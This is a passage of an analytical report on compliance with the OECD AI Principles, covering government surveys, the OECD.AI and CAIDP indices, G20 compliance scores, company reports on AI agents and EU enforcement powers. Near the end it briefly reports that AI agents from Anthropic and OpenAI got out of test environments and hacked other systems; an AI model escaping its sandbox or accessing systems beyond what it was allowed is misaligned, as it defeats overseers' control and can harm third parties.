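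Other organisations also influence the OECD. According to the background note to the current OECD text, the OECD's digital policy committee was instructed to take account of work at UNESCO, the EU and the Council of Europe. All three also belong to a coalition with the OECD through which their staff keep one another informed about AI policy. Because of this contact, wording that their texts share often has no single origin.

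### The objection about representation

If the OECD's wording spreads into laws and treaties, it matters who chose it. In its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were party to none of them, and only the seven members of the G7 were party to all of them. Critics object that a small group of mostly rich states is writing rules for everyone else.

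The OECD can reply that adherence is open to other governments, since the Recommendation "invites" them to adhere. Governments that have not adhered also take part in some of the OECD's work. In January 2024, 170 of the 1,020 AI policies in its database came from jurisdictions other than the adherents and the EU. The OECD also describes the drafting of the principles as participatory.

This answers a complaint about access better than one about authorship, because a government that signs now accepts a text that others negotiated. Firms in countries that stay out can still have to apply the OECD's wording. Kenya has not adhered, but a software firm in Nairobi that sells a hiring tool to a German employer has to check it against the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) of the AI Act, which shares 29 words with the OECD's definition.

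A more representative body than the OECD might not have produced a definition that legislators could use. UNESCO represents nearly every country and chose not to define AI, so parliaments that needed a legal definition had to find one elsewhere.

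## What surveys, indices and company reports show about compliance

The five-year implementation report requested by the OECD Council reached ministers in April 2024. The digital policy committee had already approved a 2021 report, which collected examples of adherents carrying out the recommendations to governments, and a 2023 report, which added the AI regulations that governments were preparing. In the 2024 report, the OECD concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation, relying almost entirely on evidence from the governments themselves.

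### What governments told the OECD

The main source was a database of AI policies. Twice a year, the OECD invites a contact point in each of 70 jurisdictions to describe new policies in a structured survey, with fields for budgets and target groups. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives, 850 of them from the 46 adherents and the European Union. Forty-one of the 46 adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were writing one, whereas only a few countries had a strategy in 2017.

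The OECD took this "wealth of policy initiatives" as a sign that adherents were committed to the principles. But a small grant programme counts as much as a law in this total, and governments had their own reasons to act. Canada, Japan, France and Germany all published AI strategies before the OECD adopted its text.

The adherents and the EU reported about 18 initiatives each, and the other 23 jurisdictions about seven each. This gap may not be an effect of the Principles, because the adherents are mostly richer and a government that has signed an OECD text is probably more likely to fill in an OECD survey. Comparing countries before and after they signed would be more informative, but 42 of the 46 signed on the same day.

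Some of the review's examples are not the work of adherents. Under recommendation 2.5, on international co-operation, the OECD found "progress by Adherents" and listed, among many examples, a fact-checking tool built by the UN Development Programme and used in Zambia, Kenya and Honduras.

The second source was a questionnaire sent to delegates of the Working Party on AI Governance in December 2023. Most said that adhering to the Principles had been useful, and a few were neutral. They said the main difficulty was turning the values-based principles into "practical, actionable measures", because the principles are so general. Some also lacked expertise or money. Several wanted technical standards and certification, and some asked the OECD to set up monitoring with benchmarks.

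The delegates' own working party prepared the review, so their praise is weak evidence. Their complaints are more credible because they had little reason to invent them.

The review gives no response count for the questions about implementation. Its two charts have 17 and seven respondents, and they cover the opportunities and risks of generative AI rather than compliance. The OECD overstated its evidence when it wrote that "most Adherents" saw cybersecurity threats and disinformation as the main risks, because the chart it cited has only seven respondents.

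### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD published its own benchmark, the OECD.AI Index, on 19 February 2026. It combines 28 indicators under five headings, one for each recommendation to governments (OECD, 2026). The OECD estimates missing data, converts the indicators to a common scale, then weights and combines them, so a country's score depends partly on the OECD's choice of weights and on any estimates used.

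The index's structure follows only five of the OECD AI Principles, although the OECD's website describes it as "anchored in the ten OECD AI Principles". It covers the values-based principles only where a government policy promotes them. If every employer in a country stopped checking its hiring software for bias, the country's score might not change, and it could even rise if the government spent more on AI research that year.

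The first edition has results for 2023 and 2024. Its main finding is that scores differ considerably between countries and between the five components, according to a summary in *ОЕСР* (2026) from the National Repository of Academic Texts, a Ukrainian government source. A country can be strong on research but weak on skills.

That finding can't show how many countries comply. The OECD warns that the index is neither a country ranking nor an absolute measure of implementation, so no score marks a country as compliant. The index also covers only OECD members, which leaves out adherents such as Brazil, Egypt and Singapore. Its results start in 2023, so there is no baseline from before the principles existed. Later editions will make it possible to track countries over time, though the OECD advises caution because the indicators may change.

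Indices of this kind tend to measure what governments write down. Levy Yeyati (2025) compared the leading indices of AI readiness and found that they differed from one another and gave credit for formal strategies and patents while missing innovation that starts with deployment. The OECD's index came out after Levy Yeyati wrote, and the OECD says it does not measure readiness, but it too draws heavily on policies and institutions. This is a concern because the OECD's 2026 outlook on digital government, as summarised in Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation*, found that countries tend to be better at setting strategy than at implementing and monitoring it.

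### What outsiders found

The April 2025 edition of the *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* index, published by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaigning group, ranks 80 countries, with Canada, Japan, Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom at the top. The index began in 2021 with 30 countries and 12 metrics. Because these metrics measure alignment with democratic values, the index is closer to the values-based principles than the OECD's is.

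All five leaders have adhered to the Recommendation, but the index doesn't measure only compliance with it. CAIDP has added UNESCO's recommendation and resolutions by privacy regulators to its metrics. It also gives credit for diplomacy, so a country can score well partly because it helped to write the principles. Herald Business, a South Korean newspaper, reported that CAIDP valued Japan's steady part in writing international rules, including the OECD's, although Japan's 2025 AI law has no strong penalties.

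The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks whether governments keep their summit promises. At the 2021 Rome summit, G20 leaders promised to "advance the implementation of the G20 AI Principles" with attention to small firms. The *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022) assesses what each member did over the following year. To get full marks, a member had to take strong action, such as funding or legislation, under all five recommendations to governments and give some help to small firms. Strong action under just one recommendation was enough for partial marks.

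| Result | G20 members |
|---|---|
| Full compliance (+1) | Argentina, Brazil, China, France, India, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States, European Union |
| Partial compliance (0) | Australia, Canada, Germany, Indonesia, Korea, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
| No compliance (−1) | South Africa |

The average is +0.45, which the group converts to 73%. That figure is high partly because partial compliance counts as 50%, and only ten of the 20 members complied fully. Rapson and Kirton (2024) report that members have fully met 54% of all G20 commitments, so governments seem to have treated the AI principles about as seriously as their other summit promises.

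Excluding the EU, the 13 countries that had adhered to the OECD text score 77% on average, and the six that had not score 58%. The gap is consistent with adherence helping, but the comparison is rough. The second group is very small, and its average would be 67% if South Africa had earned partial marks. Two of the non-adherents, China and India, also scored higher than Canada, Germany and Korea, which have all adhered.

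Some of the evidence behind the marks is weak. Argentina's full score relies partly on general technology grants and on support for 68 "knowledge economy" hubs, and it is unclear how much of that money was related to AI. Like the OECD's index, this exercise did not cover the values-based principles.

Two years later every member scored 100% on AI. The rise from 73% reflects an easier promise, since in 2023 members promised only to promote international co-operation and further discussions on governing AI. The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) counts a seminar on web accessibility and AI, and the UN's consensus resolution of March 2024, among Argentina's actions.

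*G7 France*, a 2026 publication with results from the G7 Research Group, gives the G7 a compliance score of 94% for promises made in 2024, and 83% by December 2025 for those made in 2025. These scores are hard to use for a different reason: they combine AI with other digital and quantum policy.

### What companies report

The best evidence on how companies behave comes from reports on a separate text, the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 agreed in 2023 under the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD launched a voluntary reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies answer questions on seven themes, including risk evaluation, security, incident management and the labelling of synthetic content, and the OECD publishes the answers. Several themes overlap with principles 1.3 to 1.5.

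Companies filed 25 reports under the first version in 2025. The OECD simplified the form in 2026 and opened it to more kinds of company, and 31 reports came in between June and September, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (November 2026). The increase may be due more to the easier form than to greater enthusiasm among leading developers. A fuller analysis will draw on reports that arrive by 15 January 2027.

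The 2026 reports are most informative about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, for uses from customer service to healthcare. The OECD found that 20 of the 26 described specific ways to identify the risks of agents, and 16 explained how they manage those risks over an agent's lifecycle. Only eight described assessing the whole system, meaning the model and the tools, data and other software it can access.

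That last number is low, given that these companies volunteered to publish their safety practices. Companies that volunteer probably have better practices than those that don't, so the share across the whole industry could well be lower. A model that can only draft emails is much less dangerous than the same model with access to a payroll system, so assessing the model alone misses much of the risk. Some of the other 18 may assess the whole agent without having mentioned it.

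The companies also write the answers themselves, so a report can show that a firm says it has a procedure for agents, but not how often staff follow it or whether it works. The new form combines tick-boxes with written descriptions, which makes the reports easier to compare but not more reliable.

One OECD dataset draws on media reports rather than information from companies and governments. In a speech reproduced in Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026), Cormann said that AI incidents and hazards in the media rose from an average of 92 a month in 2022 to 324 in 2025. This increase is weak evidence that the principles failed, because far more people used AI in 2025 and journalists paid it more attention. Judging whether AI had become safer to use would require at least the number of incidents per use, which press reports can't supply.

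### Guidance for companies, and a way to complain

In February 2026 the OECD published a manual for companies, the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, after governments asked for something more practical than the principles. The guidance connects the AI principles to the older OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which cover labour, human rights, the environment and other business conduct. The OECD says all its members, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance.

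The OECD sets out six steps in the guidance, all voluntary. For the company with the hiring tool, they would look roughly like this:

1. Make responsible use of AI part of company policy and decide who is in charge of it.
2. Look for harm, for instance by comparing rejection rates for older and younger applicants.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce any harm, if necessary by switching the tool off.
4. Track whether the fix worked.
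5. Tell people what the company found and did.
6. Put things right, perhaps by reconsidering applicants whom the tool wrongly rejected.

This is much closer to an instruction than "respect the rule of law", and the sixth step goes beyond the principles' clause on disputing a result. But the guidance sets no threshold for compliance, and the OECD describes its examples as neither exhaustive nor suitable for every situation.

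OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that lobbied for a stronger text, was disappointed with the guidance. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the network objects that the guidance does not list the many ways AI can harm people and the environment, or address repressive governments that misuse AI. It still considers the guidance useful, partly because campaigners can cite it in complaints.

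The AI principles have no complaint procedure of their own, but the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises do. Governments that adhere to the Guidelines must set up an office called a National Contact Point. A trade union that believes a multinational's hiring tool discriminates against older applicants, for example, can complain to the contact point, which decides whether the case merits examination, offers to mediate and publishes a statement at the end. The office can't fine the company, order compensation or force it to attend.

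This remedy is modest, but it lets an outsider start a case about a named company, which neither the OECD's policy database nor the Hiroshima reports do. The new guidance makes it easier to bring such cases about AI, and Australia's contact point (AusNCP) already promotes it to businesses in a notice titled *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. A complaint would be about the Guidelines, with the AI principles as supporting material. It would also have to be about a company, so nobody can complain to a contact point about a government that ignores the recommendations addressed to it.

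The Guidelines are voluntary for companies, but a binding Decision requires governments to set up contact points. Governments could have combined the voluntary AI principles with a binding duty to hear complaints in the same way.

### Policies that governments withdrew

The 2024 review's account of how adherents were carrying out the principles included Canada's AI bill and the US executive order of October 2023, neither of which lasted a year after the review came out.

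The Canadian bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have placed legal duties on the developers and operators of "high-impact" systems, which the government expected to include software for screening job applicants. It lapsed in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament suspended. Three months later, Canada was among the leaders in the 2025 edition of CAIDP's index, which covered 2024.

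President Biden's order required the developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Neither Canada nor the United States broke the Recommendation by doing this, and both remained adherents with the same standing as before. Recommendation 2.3 leaves governments to adapt their rules "as appropriate", and a government can call a repeal an adaptation. The disappearance of a policy therefore does not count as a failure to implement, even though the policy may have counted as implementation while it existed. As a result, a tally of policies can record activity but can hardly ever show that a government has stopped complying.

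Other countries moved in the opposite direction. Korea, which told the OECD that it had based its AI strategy on the principles, passed a general AI law in December 2024 that took effect in January 2026. The two withdrawals cannot be treated as typical, but they show that the principles were not enough to preserve a policy when a new government opposed it or parliament stalled.

### What a regulator can do that the OECD can't

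By contrast, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

The Commission may soon use these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The OECD principles also cover such incidents. The OECD can invite the companies to fill in a voluntary report, but it can't demand documents from them or fine them.

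Binding law has gaps as well. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that some lawyers argue an exemption for research puts this kind of testing outside the AI Act. If they are right, the OECD principles cover the incident and the AI Act doesn't, even though only the Act carries sanctions. Legislators can also postpone binding rules, as the EU did with those for high-risk systems. But the EU had to amend a law in public to do so, whereas a government that loses interest in the OECD principles can stop following them without any formal step.

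### The case for soft law

In 2019, the realistic alternatives to a non-binding text were probably a treaty among fewer countries or no agreement at all. Treaties can also be slow. The Council of Europe's convention, for example, still lacks the ratifications it needs. Fewer countries would probably have joined the OECD text if it had included sanctions.

Defenders of the voluntary approach can also point to its speed. The OECD rewrote its definition of an AI system within a year of ChatGPT's release, while the EU took more than three years to turn the Commission's draft AI Act into law. Speed helps most with definitions and other shared vocabulary, which are useful as soon as people adopt them. It helps less with duties that cost money, because companies can ignore them if they are voluntary.

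The best precedent for the AI Principles is the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines, which helped to produce enforceable rules. Australia passed its Privacy Act eight years later, in 1988, and the preamble refers to the guidelines as part of the reason for the law. Seven years after their adoption in May 2019, the AI Principles are not obviously late by comparison.

However, it is also hard to tell how much the OECD's privacy guidelines influenced later law. Sweden, West Germany and France had data protection laws before 1980, and the Council of Europe opened a binding convention in January 1981, only four months after the OECD adopted its guidelines. The United States accepted the guidelines in 1980 and still had no general federal privacy law more than forty years later. The guidelines gave countries that wanted a privacy law a common starting point, but they could not substitute for a law where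 the legislature did not want one.
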